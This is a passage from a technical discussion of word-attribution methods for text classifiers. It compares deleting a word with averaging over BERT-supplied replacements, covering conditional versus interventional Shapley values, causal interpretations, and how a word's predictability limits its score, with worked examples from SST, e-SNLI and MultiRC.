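It is less clear how far the argument applies to deleting a single word in an ordinarily trained classifier. Deletion introduces no unfamiliar symbol, and a reviewer could often have written the shortened text. SST-2 is a particularly mild case because its training examples include phrases as well as sentences. Hase and colleagues report that these examples average 11 tokens, compared with 23 in the validation set. A classifier trained on SST-2 has therefore been trained on many fragments, although these are intact phrases, not sentences with a word missing from the middle. One could test whether deletion is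 misleading by training several classifiers from different initial weights and checking whether the deletion scores of the same words vary more than their averaged scores do. Hase and colleagues trained ten classifiers per condition, but they compared accuracy on damaged texts, not the stability of individual scores.

### The case for deletion

Scoring a word by deletion takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A score of 0.3 means that the classifier's probability falls by 0.3 when the word is removed from the text, which anyone with the classifier can check.

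An averaged score also depends on the language model that supplies the replacements, and that model makes mistakes. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce grammatical text that makes no sense for the task, and that even the best ones sometimes produce ungrammatical text. An odd averaged score may therefore come from the classifier or from the replacements, and one has to look through the replacements to find out which.

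Pham and colleagues reason that if deleting a word confused classifiers, accuracy on the resulting texts should drop sharply. They tested this with BERT classifiers on three tasks: SST (whole sentences from film reviews), e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations), and MultiRC (reading comprehension).

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original texts (%) | 87.83 | 90.92 | 69.10 |
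| Loss after deleting one token (points) | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Loss after replacing one token with BERT (points) | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |

The losses from deletion are small, and on e-SNLI they are nearly the same as those from replacement. Pham and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that single-word scores need realistic replacements at all. (Removing about half the words costs far more accuracy, and they don't extend the claim to that case.)

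The result does rule out the classifier in the masterpiece example, at least for the models tested. If the SST classifier labelled every damaged sentence "negative", its accuracy would fall to the share of negative reviews in the data, but it stayed at about 84 per cent.

### Accuracy can hold while the probabilities move

This test could easily miss a milder distortion, because accuracy changes only when the most probable label changes, whereas an attribution score changes whenever the probability does. In the comma example, [PAD] lowers the output from 0.979 to 0.890, but the classifier still correctly labels the review positive. If every erasure in a dataset had that effect, accuracy would not fall, yet every comma would score about 2.5 bits.

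Deleting a word can also lower the measured accuracy by changing what the text means. If we delete "not" from "not funny", a classifier that switches to "positive" is correct, but the test counts it as an error because the label comes from the original text. Some of the 3.52 points lost on SST must come from such cases. We don't know how many, so we can't say how much of the loss comes from the classifier misreading broken sentences.

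Comparing deletion with replacement doesn't separate the two either. BERT often puts the original word back, which leaves the text unchanged, so the classifier can't lose accuracy. Pham and colleagues report that BERT's first choice matches the original word about 49 per cent of the time on SST, 59 per cent on e-SNLI and 65 per cent on MultiRC. They don't specify whether the replacements in their accuracy test were BERT's first choices. If they were, the loss per text that actually changed would be roughly 4.3 points on SST, 12 on e-SNLI and 0.7 on MultiRC. On the first two tasks, that is more than the loss from deletion. This is unsurprising, because a new word can contradict the old one, while a deletion usually just leaves something out, but it makes loss of accuracy a poor measure of how unnatural a text is.

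A better test would measure how much the probabilities change. Pham and colleagues come closest with a table of average absolute scores. On MultiRC, the average token scored 0.09 with deletion and 0.02 with averaging. On SST, the scores were 0.22 and 0.17. If these were differences in probability, a shift of 0.09 from losing one token in 299 would suggest that the outputs move a good deal while accuracy barely changes. But Pham and colleagues say the scores lie between −1 and 1, while their formula gives log-odds differences, which can be much larger. They must have rescaled the scores, and without knowing how, we can't convert them back into changes in probability.

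The accuracy test rebuts the extreme version of the charge that deletion misleads the classifier, but it leaves the mild version open. The evidence for the mild version is also incomplete, because Kim and colleagues tested only [PAD] and [UNK]. Pham and colleagues added plain deletion to the comparison. A classifier's odd response to a symbol in the middle of a sentence is a reason to avoid the symbol, and deleting the word already does that.

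### Missing words in newer models

Papers on newer language models repeat this objection to deletion more often than they measure the effect. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that leaving words out of a prompt often disrupts its grammar and makes the generated text erratic. One version of its method uses GPT-4o mini to supply neutral words that fit the sentence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that deleting tokens can shift the distribution, and uses replacement in its own tests. *Noiser* (2025) argues that replacement can also push a text off-distribution, even when the substitution is small. If that is right, averaging over replacements reduces the problem without removing it.

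*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) includes measurements for texts that lose many words. It studies missingness bias, a measurable tendency to favour certain labels when parts of the input are missing, which is related to the masterpiece problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong compare how often a model predicts each label on intact and damaged inputs, and express the gap as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In their clearest example, a brain-scan classifier switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour is still visible. For text, they replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the words in medical exam questions with a placeholder and gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta.

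Sridhar and colleagues found that a small correction to the outputs often reduces the bias at least as well as retraining the model. The correction takes the model's raw numbers z, one per label, and replaces them with Wz + b. For two labels, W and b contain six numbers, chosen so that the corrected output for a text with missing words matches the model's own label for the intact text. This takes far less computation than averaging and needs no replacement words. But the target is the intact text's label even when the missing words decided it, so the correction may also hide some of their real effect.

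These results are only weak evidence about deleting one word. In Sridhar and colleagues' experience, the bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is missing. The smallest share they removed from the exam questions was a tenth, which would be two words in a 20-word review. Using the placeholder is also more like replacing a word with [UNK] than like deleting it and closing the gap.

Deleting punctuation can lower a language model's accuracy, which bears on the comma example's assumption that a comma can't matter much. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, deleted all punctuation from the questions in two benchmarks and tested four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the model has to find facts scattered through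 a long text.

These losses have the same two possible explanations as Kim and colleagues' comma. The punctuation may have carried information, or the models may do worse on unpunctuated text because their training data contained little of it. But Razzhigaev and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed nothing from the text. They took a model's internal vectors for a single token and trained a second network to reconstruct the text before that token. The reconstruction worked best from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and nouns were among the worst. In these models, the vectors at a comma therefore hold a good deal of information about the preceding words. A high score for a comma could accurately reflect how such a model works, even if it looks odd to a reader.

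## Which replacement distribution to use, and what each assumes

A marginalisation score compares a word with a set of alternatives, so changing the alternatives changes the score even if the text and the classifier stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' example of a negative review, "bit" weakens "disappointing". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the original review, 0.98 with "very" in place of "bit" and 0.70 with "mildly". With "very" as the only alternative, "bit" would score −0.08, but with "mildly" as the only alternative it would score +0.20 and count as evidence *for* "negative".

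A word's score depends on how its replacements are weighted as well as on which replacements are used. When Harbecke drew replacements for "glum" in "good film, but very glum.", ten different words came up at least twice. Weighted by how often he drew them, these words give "glum" a score of about 0.51 for "positive". With equal weights, the score is only 0.27, because the weight of "bad", which makes the review negative, falls from 41 per cent to 10.

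### Four distributions for film reviews

Kim and colleagues tried four replacement distributions on film reviews from SST-2, with a BERT classifier as the target model. The distributions differ in whether they take account of the words around the gap and of the kind of text being scored:

| Distribution | Weight of a candidate token | Depends on the surrounding words | Depends on the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
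| Uniform | 1/30,522 for every token | no | no |
| Word frequency | its share of the tokens in the training data | no | yes |
| Pre-trained BERT | BERT's probability at the masked position | yes | no |
| Fine-tuned BERT | the same, after two further passes of training on SST-2 | yes | yes |

The uniform distribution gives the word piece "##less" the same weight as "film". Most of the resulting texts aren't English, so the average comes mainly from off-distribution inputs, which averaging was supposed to avoid. The uniform distribution also takes the most computation, because each token's weight is about 0.000033, above Kim and colleagues' usual cut-off of 0.00001, so the cut-off removes no tokens. Weighting by word frequency favours tokens such as "the" and the comma in every gap, whether or not they fit. Kim and colleagues report that the uniform distribution failed to give an accurate explanation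 and that word frequencies gave a slightly clearer but still misleading one.

Pre-trained BERT highlighted the words Kim and colleagues considered important, but it also gave "film" a score of 0.256 and "movie" 0.631. Fine-tuning BERT lowered those two scores to 0.007 and 0.321. Kim and colleagues considered the fine-tuned model's scores the most reasonable of the four and expect explanations to improve as language models do.

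Harbecke's draws suggest why fine-tuning would have this effect. His pre-trained BERT produced "film" at most once in 100 draws for "good [MASK], but very glum." With the word masked, nothing in the sentence shows that it comes from a film review. The replacements included "news" and "idea", which turn the review negative and so raise the score of "film". "Work", one of the few listed words that could refer to a film, leaves the output at 0.99, so averaging over words like it would give "film" a score close to zero. A BERT fine-tuned on reviews should give higher probability to such words and to "film" itself.

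This is thin evidence that fine-tuning makes the scores more accurate. Kim and colleagues judge a few sentences by eye and give no deletion curve or other measurement for this comparison. They also rely on a reader's expectation that "film" has little to do with sentiment, but a classifier may respond to the word anyway, as Harbecke's did when "idea" replaced it. The higher and lower scores can both be correct for the same classifier, because the higher one compares "film" with nouns from general English and the lower one compares it with nouns from reviews.

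Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 for use with LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time, and filled each gap with only the likeliest word. They then compared the scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important. The agreement, measured by F1 (1 is a perfect match), was 0.557 whether or not BERT was fine-tuned, and 0.568 when LIME deleted the words instead. Fine-tuning therefore showed no gain on this measure over a whole dataset, although human highlights are a poor standard for what a classifier does, and results for LIME may not carry over to replacing single words.

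Harbecke writes that someone should investigate how the choice of language model affects the explanations of different classifiers, but that this would take vast resources. He chose the smaller BERT as a compromise so he could score whole datasets. To explain a single text, he recommends using a collection of the best-fitting language models available.

### What the average takes for granted

The most basic assumption is that the language model's probabilities match the text the classifier will be used on. Harbecke takes this to include any text on which users would expect the classifier to work well, not just the dataset. Fine-tuning on SST-2 therefore helps only as far as SST-2 resembles that text. If a shop uses the classifier to sort comments about telephones, a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2's film reviews may be worse than the original BERT because it gives too much probability to words like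 "film".

The assumption fails for CoLA because a language model favours grammatical sentences and many of CoLA's are ungrammatical. Harbecke says his approximation is valid only if all the data is supposed to be grammatical.

The method also assumes that exactly one token belongs in the gap, which rules out an empty gap, longer phrases, and words split into several tokens. A reviewer could easily have written "It's also, clearly great fun", but that sentence gets no weight in the missing comma's score because it is one token shorter than the original. One could give the empty gap some weight, but a masked language model that always predicts a token provides no probability for it.

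A fluent replacement may still make no sense for the task. Harbecke's draws for "film" include "morning" and "lord", which give "good morning, but very glum." and "good lord, but very glum." The classifier rates both as negative, with probabilities of 0.0064 and 0.007 for "positive". Both therefore raise the score of "film", although neither text is a review and there's no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on reviews to be reliable on them. So replacements that are likely in general English can bring back the problem of off-distribution inputs. It's unclear how often this happens, since it depends on how clearly the remaining words indicate the topic.

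The fourth assumption is that one can combine the two networks' probabilities even though they don't come from a single joint distribution. This assumption is needed only for Kim and colleagues' interpretation of the average as the probability of the label given the incomplete text. Suppose the masked language model gives half the weight to words for which the classifier returns 1 and half to words for which it returns 0, so the average is 0.5. To conclude that the incomplete review has an even chance of being positive, one would also have to assume that the classifier's certainty is justified and that reviewers use the two groups equally often.

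The average in Harbecke and Alt's formula can be read more modestly as the classifier's expected output when the gap is filled with a word sampled from BERT's probabilities. This expected output is well defined for any classifier and any language model, even if the two are unrelated. Whether it is useful still depends on the other three assumptions.

### In context or independently of it

Unlike word frequencies, BERT's probabilities depend on the rest of the sentence. Researchers who explain models of tabular data have long disagreed about the same choice, mostly in connection with Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory and treat an input's features as players who join a game one at a time, with the model's output as the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins, over all possible orders of joining.

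Features that haven't joined yet are missing, so the method needs something to put in their place. If S is the set of features that have joined, with values x_S, there are two common ways to compute the model's output v(S):

- Contextual replacement: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- Independent replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E means the average over the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) explains the difference using rows of a table. Contextual replacement averages over the rows whose known features match the input. Independent replacement uses every row, but overwrites the known features with the input's values. The literature usually calls contextual replacement "conditional" or "observational", and independent replacement "marginal" or "interventional". The two agree only if the features are mutually independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive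 Feature Attribution*), and words in a sentence almost never are.

The main objection to contextual replacement is that it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. A model has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and simply returns the first one, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Suppose both are 1:

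1. With neither input known, the average output is 1/2.
2. If x₂ joins first, contextual replacement infers that x₁ must also be 1. The average rises to 1, and x₂ gets credit for 1/2.
3. If x₂ joins after x₁, the output is already 1 and x₂ gets nothing.

x₂ gets a Shapley value of 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0, even though the model ignores it. With independent replacement, knowing x₂ doesn't affect the values used for x₁, so x₂ gets zero in both orders.

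Real data shows the same effect. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under contextual Shapley values, because it correlates with the features the model used, but received none under independent Shapley values.

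Independent replacement has a different problem because it produces impossible inputs, such as the schoolchild with a retirement pension or Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, add that someone can exploit this by building a model that behaves well on unrealistic inputs, which hides its bias from an explanation that relies on them.

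### True to the model or to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model, because only features the model uses can change its decision. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug's success cares about the data and uses the model only to study them.

For the bank, they trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking used independent values than when it used contextual ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set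 to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument for independent replacement but isn't a separate test of it.

The test of the biologist's case used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model fitted to these data was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by contextual values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent values, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But a model that spreads weight over correlated genes did about as well with independent values and took seconds to fit, while the contextual calculation took six hours.

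Michiels and colleagues accept that the two kinds of score suit different users, but dispute the labels. They say that contextual values reflect both the model and the data, and give two examples in which a model uses only one of two correlated features. In court, a model might use a previous conviction but not race. The explanation should then give race no credit, to show that the model itself has no racial bias. In a hospital, a model might use a high heart rate but not obesity. The explanation should arguably still give obesity some credit, since a patient who loses weight may lower their heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack.

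Rozenfeld rejects the compromise and calls contextual replacement fundamentally flawed. He shows that, for two features, the contextual Shapley value averages two causal accounts, one in which the first feature affects the second and one in which the second affects the first. Both accounts may be false, for example when a third factor makes the two features occur together. He considers the impossible inputs produced by independent replacement a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation could reduce.

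His criticism is strongest if the score is supposed to measure causes. Harbecke asks what information a word adds to what the rest of the text already provides. For that purpose, it is legitimate to infer one word from another even if neither caused the other. Michiels and colleagues' hospital example is more open to the criticism, because whether losing weight helps the patient is a causal question, and they say that contextual values rest on association.

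The practical problem is also much larger for text than for most tables. Kim and colleagues' word-frequency distribution is independent replacement applied to one word at a time. It puts "the" where an adjective belongs and a comma where the sentence needs a verb, so most of the outputs in the average come from broken sentences. One could draw only words of the same part of speech, but that already uses some of the context. If one cares about how a classifier behaves on real reviews, these broken sentences are a reason to prefer contextual replacement, as long as the objection about unused features can be answered.

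### Whether the average is a causal effect

In Pham and colleagues' causal reading of the average, the effect of a word is

f(x) − E[f(x) | do(T = 0)]

where T = 1 means keeping the word and T = 0 means "realistically removing" it. The symbol do(), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets a variable instead of merely observing its value. Pham and colleagues equate the expected output under do(T = 0) with the average over BERT's candidates. By this standard, they call deletion a biased estimate of the effect.

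Janzing and colleagues use the same notation and arrive at a different distribution. They distinguish the features of real things from the values that someone feeds into a model. Waist size and body mass index go together in people, but changing one input to a program doesn't change the other. Setting the known inputs therefore leaves the missing ones with their natural distribution, without any conditioning:

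E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Y is the model's output. For a sentence with one gap, this formula fills the gap according to word frequencies, without using BERT's predictions from the context.

The two formulas don't contradict each other, because they describe different interventions. Janzing and colleagues fix the known inputs and let the missing one vary as it does across the data. Pham and colleagues change one word by a rule, and BERT's probabilities are part of the rule. In fact, any distribution q could serve. If we draw a word from q, put it in the gap and run the classifier, the expected drop in its output is

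f(x) − Σ q(w) · f(x₋ᵢ, w)

The score measures a real causal effect on the classifier's output whether q is uniform, the word frequencies or BERT's probabilities, because we change only the input. Causal notation is therefore no reason to prefer BERT. Pham and colleagues' preference comes from the word "realistically" in their definition of T. Likewise, deleting the word measures the effect of deletion exactly, and is biased only as an estimate of the effect of a realistic replacement.

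The average supports a causal claim about the classifier, but not about what the reviewer would have written instead. Some of the words around the gap may be there only because of the word we masked, like the "on" in "it depends on the script" when we mask "depends". A writer who had chosen another verb might have changed those words too, but BERT uses them to estimate which verbs are likely.

### A word the classifier ignores

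The objection about unused features doesn't affect a score for which only one word is missing. *Null importance* (2026) defines a causally irrelevant feature as one whose setting never changes the distribution of the outcome. For one gap in a fixed sentence, this means that the classifier returns the same output, say k, for every token in the gap. The original word is one of those tokens, so f(x) = k. The average is also k:

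Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ, w) = k · Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) = k

If a classifier gives the same output k whichever word fills a position, the word's score there is k − k = 0, and the log-odds difference is also zero. This only requires the replacement weights to add up to one, so it holds for all four of Kim and colleagues' distributions, even if the language model is poor. Deletion doesn't guarantee a zero score, because a classifier that ignores which word is in the position may still respond to the text being one token shorter.

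A decomposition by Michiels and colleagues shows where the misplaced credit comes from. When feature i joins a set S of known features, its contextual contribution is the sum of two parts:

- Direct part: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | x_S] − E[f(X) | x_S]
- Indirect part: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | x_S, x_i] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | x_S]

The direct part is the effect of setting feature i while the other missing features, X_rest, keep the distribution they had. The indirect part is the effect of updating that distribution given feature i. If the model ignores feature i, the direct part is zero and any credit must come from the indirect part. When feature i is the only one missing, X_rest is empty, so the indirect part is zero. The direct part is then f(x) minus the average of f over replacements for feature i, which is the marginalisation score. This score is therefore zero for a feature the model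 ignores.

With two gaps, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a classifier ignores the word "fun" in "great fun" and returns 0.9 if the word before it is praise and 0.5 if it isn't. If we mask both words, BERT might give praise a probability of 0.2 in the first gap, for an average output of 0.58. If we then put "fun" back, praise becomes more likely, say 0.6, and the average rises to 0.74. "Fun" gets credit for 0.16 because it changed BERT's prediction, although it had no effect on the classifier. (The numbers are invented.)

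The misplaced credit arises when a method compares two texts that both have gaps, as Shapley values do at all but the last step. Having several words missing isn't enough to cause it. If a classifier ignores every word in a group and we replace the whole group at once, the group scores zero by the same proof.

The choice between contextual and independent replacement still matters for a single word that the classifier uses. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model uses only x₁, and both inputs equal 1. Removing only x₁ gives it a score of 1/2 with independent replacement, but zero with contextual replacement because x₂ predicts x₁ perfectly.

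## Why predictable words score low

Words in a sentence often predict one another almost as well as x₂ predicts x₁ in that example. If the surrounding text nearly determines a word, that word's marginalisation score is close to zero, even if the classifier depends on it. Pham and colleagues call this a major theoretical flaw of averaging.

An example from e-SNLI shows why predictable words score low. The premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and the hypothesis is "A group of people prepare cars for racing", so the correct label is "contradiction". When we mask "hot", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997, because hardly any other word fits before "air balloons". The average over replacements therefore nearly equals f(x), the classifier's output for the original text, and subtracting it from f(x) leaves a score close to zero. Human annotators marked "hot" and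 "air" as important, but both words score near zero regardless of how the classifier uses them.

### How predictability shrinks the score

Let q be the word's predictability, the probability that the masked language model gives the original word in its own place. Let m be the average output over all the *other* words, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. The original word contributes q · f(x) to the full average and the other words contribute the rest:

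average = q · f(x) + (1 − q) · m

Subtracting this from f(x) gives

score = (1 − q) · (f(x) − m)

The gap f(x) − m is how far the output falls, on average, when a different word replaces the original. The factor 1 − q comes only from the language model. Since the gap can't be larger than 1, the score can't be larger than 1 − q. Harbecke notes that any score computed as a difference of probabilities lies between f(x) − 1 and f(x). For an averaged score, both ends of that range are multiplied by 1 − q, so the range is narrower for more predictable words.

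The word "good" in "good film, but very glum." is a moderate example of this effect. BERT drew "good" itself in 34 of the 75 listed draws, so q is about 0.45. The average output for the other 41 draws is 0.54, which is 0.44 below the original 0.98. Multiplying 0.44 by 1 − q, or 0.55, gives the score of 0.24 found earlier, so predictability reduces the gap by almost half.

Pham and colleagues report BERT's probabilities for several words that show a much stronger effect. The table below includes the balloons, along with words from a positive review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director and a negative one about a director who "spends too much time wallowing" in a character's angst.

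| Original word | Predictability q | Next candidates | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.9997 | compressed (0.0001) | 0.0003 |
| air | 0.9877 | water (0.0102), helium (0.0008) | 0.012 |
| balloons | 0.9628 | balloon (0.0282), engines (0.0019) | 0.037 |
| stepping | 0.9793 | rolling (0.0050), casting (0.0021) | 0.021 |
| stone | 0.9760 | stones (0.0048), point (0.0043) | 0.024 |
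| much | 0.9987 | little (0.0011), some (0.0001) | 0.0013 |

A word reaches the largest possible score only if f(x) is 1 and every alternative brings the output down to 0. This is unlikely for "balloons", because three quarters of the remaining probability goes to "balloon". If the classifier treats the singular like the plural, "balloons" can score at most 0.009. The limit on a word's score therefore depends on the total probability of all the words that the classifier treats like the original, which can be higher than q.

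### How many words this affects

As mentioned earlier, BERT often guesses the masked word correctly. Pham and colleagues also report how often it does so for words that annotators marked as important, and the average probability of its correct guesses:

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top guess is the original, all tokens (%) | 48.9 | 59.4 | 64.8 |
| Top guess is the original, tokens marked important by annotators (%) | 41.3 | 42.7 | 68.6 |
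| Mean probability of the top guess when it is the original | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On SST and e-SNLI, BERT correctly guesses the words that annotators consider important less often than other words. This makes the objection somewhat less serious for those datasets, since the easiest words to guess tend to be ones like "of" and "the". MultiRC doesn't show this pattern, probably because its annotators marked whole sentences, including the small words.

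Pham and colleagues attribute the rise from SST to MultiRC to the length of the texts, since more context makes a missing word easier to guess. Repetition probably contributes too. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise mentions "a piece of John Deere equipment" and the hypothesis is "John Deere equipment is being worked on by two farmers". BERT gives "John" and "equipment" probabilities above 0.97, and their appearance in both sentences must make them easier to guess. The overlap between the sentences is also good evidence for the label, "entailment". This is a problem for averaging, because the same repetition can make a word both useful to the classifier and easy to predict.

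Pham and colleagues derive an "empirical upper-bound of 0.19" on a word's score from the mean probability of about 0.81. This is an average limit for the words that BERT guesses correctly. A word with a predictability of 0.6 can score up to 0.4, and one with 0.99 only up to 0.01. For about half of the tokens on SST, BERT's top guess is some other word, so the original has a probability of at most 0.5 and its limit is at least 0.5.

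Their figures also give a rough range for the average limit over *all* tokens. Where BERT's top guess is wrong, q lies between 0 and 0.5. Combined with the table, this puts the average limit at 0.34 to 0.60 on SST, 0.31 to 0.52 on e-SNLI, and 0.27 to 0.45 on MultiRC. So averaging still allows fairly large scores overall, but the limit is much lower for some words than for others.

Using only the ten most likely candidates, as Pham and colleagues do, makes the limits on words' scores even more uneven. Suppose the original word has a probability of 0.50 and the ten candidates together have 0.81, the average on SST-2. After rescaling, the original word has a weight of 0.62, and the limit on its score falls from 0.50 to 0.38. An original word that isn't among the ten has no weight, so its predictability doesn't affect its score.

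### The limit in bits

The limit of 1 − q applies to differences in probability, not to the log-odds differences that Kim and colleagues use. Pham and colleagues report individual log-odds scores as high as 11.7, so a limit of 0.19 can't apply on that scale.

To find the limit that does apply, suppose again that every other word brings the output down to 0. The average is then q · f, writing f for f(x), and the log-odds difference becomes

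log₂[f/(1 − f)] − log₂[qf/(1 − qf)] = log₂[(1 − qf)/(q(1 − f))]

This limit depends on the classifier's output as well as on the word's predictability:

| Predictability q | Limit on the probability difference | Bits at f = 0.9 | Bits at f = 0.99 | Bits at f = 0.999 | Bits at f = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
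| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 2.0 |

With f = 0.999, a word with a predictability of 0.81 can score up to 7.9 bits, while "hot" can score at most 0.38 bits. The objection therefore holds for nearly certain words but is overstated for a word at 0.81. Such a word still scores 4.3 bits even if the other words lower the output only to an average of 0.9.

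The reason is that a log-odds difference counts two changes at once. Writing μ for the full average, we can split it as follows:

score = log₂(f/μ) + log₂[(1 − μ)/(1 − f)]

The more predictable a word is, the less it can raise the probability of the label being explained. Since μ is at least q · f, the ratio f/μ is at most 1/q, so for q = 0.81 the log-ratio is at most 0.30 bits. The same limit applies to words in a prompt under the log-ratio score of *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. The total probability of the other labels can change by a much larger factor. In the extreme case μ = q · f, with f = 0.999, averaging over replacements raises that total from 0.001 to 0.191, an increase of 7.6 bits.

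For "hot", the limit in bits stays small as long as BERT gives other words less total probability than the classifier gives other labels. At f = 0.999, BERT gives other words 0.0003 and the classifier gives other labels 0.001. At f = 0.9999, the classifier gives other labels only 0.0001, and the limit rises to 2 bits. Such high confidence is not unusual. The classifier's confidence is 0.9994 or higher for two of the five reviews whose scores Pham and colleagues print in full.

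When the classifier is confident, the change of scale does not help words that count against the label. If every alternative raises the output to 1, the score is log₂[qf/(1 − q(1 − f))]. With f = 0.999 and q = 0.81, the score is only −0.30 bits, whereas a word that supports the label can score up to +7.9 bits.

Switching to log-odds also leaves the ranking of the words within a text unchanged. Take a text with f = 0.999 and two invented words:

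| | Predictability q | Average output with other words | Gap | Probability difference | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.190 | 7.9 |
| Word B | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.249 | 0.224 | 8.2 |

Replacing word A with a different word has four times the effect of replacing word B, yet B ranks higher on both scales. A reader looking only at the size of the log-odds scores would see that both words matter. Tests that remove the highest-scored words first, such as the deletion curve, use only the ranking, so a predictable word is at the same disadvantage in them on either scale.

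### Resetting the classifier's last layer

Pham and colleagues also look for the effect in an experiment, using a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. An attribution score is supposed to describe a particular classifier, so it should change if someone ruins that classifier. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random ones and compared each token's score before and after. They did this with three classifiers for SST-2 and three for e-SNLI:

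| | SST-2 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion scores that change sign (%) | 71.41 ± 17.12 | 56.07 ± 21.82 |
| Marginalisation scores that change sign (%) | 62.27 ± 17.75 | 49.57 ± 20.35 |
| Average change in size, deletion | 0.46 ± 0.18 | 0.26 ± 0.14 |
| Average change in size, marginalisation | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.12 |

They conclude that averaging is less sensitive to the classifier than deletion. The differences are small compared with the spreads. On SST-2, the two sign-change rates differ by nine points, about half of either spread. If the spreads describe variation between sentences, the averages could still differ reliably, but the result for a single sentence would be hard to predict.

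A more serious problem is that predictability makes scores smaller but can't explain why they change sign. In the factorisation, 1 − q is positive for any word that BERT doesn't predict with complete certainty, so the score always has the same sign as the gap f(x) − m. The same holds in log-odds.

It's also doubtful that more sign changes mean more sensitivity. Suppose there are two labels, as on SST-2, and we reverse the sign of every number in the random layer. The labels then swap probabilities, and every deletion and marginalisation score changes sign. Random weights normally come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so a layer and its reversed copy are equally likely. Over many resets, both methods should therefore average 50 per cent sign changes, ignoring scores of exactly zero. Figures of 71 and 62 per cent suggest that these particular random layers reversed the original direction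 more often than not, which could easily happen by chance with only three classifiers.

The changes in size are better evidence for the objection. If we measure differences in probability, a reset changes the score by 1 − q times the change in the gap, so the scores of predictable words must change less. Marginalisation scores may change less on SST-2 partly because they are smaller (0.17 on average for SST, against 0.22 for deletion). But on e-SNLI both averages are 0.15, and the deletion scores still change more.

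In the balloon example, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three resets. The formula already implies this for "hot" unless the classifier's outputs are extremely close to 0 or 1. The test confirms that the factor 1 − q matters in practice, but it doesn't reveal a separate fault.

### Leaving out the original word

An obvious fix is to leave the original word out of the average and compare f(x) with m alone. For differences in probability, this divides the score by 1 − q, which would raise the score of "good" from 0.24 to 0.44. In the log-odds version, one would subtract the log-odds of m from those of f(x), and predictability would no longer limit the score.

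The repaired score arguably fits Kim and colleagues' question better than their formula does. They ask how the model would react "if there were other tokens instead of each token", which suggests *different* tokens. But their formula estimates the probability of the label when the word is unknown, and an unknown word may be the original one. Excluding the original word changes the condition from "we don't know the word" to "the word is something else".

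Pham and colleagues reject this repair. They argue that the other tokens have a total likelihood of 0, so putting them in the text would create the off-distribution inputs that averaging was meant to avoid. The total is actually 1 − q. At a predictability of 0.81, the other words share 0.19 of the probability and are often natural. For "good", they include "nice", "great" and "fine".

A replacement can be natural even when its probability is very low. In "spends too much time wallowing", BERT gives "much" a probability of 0.9987 and "little" 0.0011, but "spends too little time wallowing" is good English and reverses the criticism. The repaired score for "much" would mainly compare it with "little", which seems a reasonable way to find out whether the classifier uses the word.

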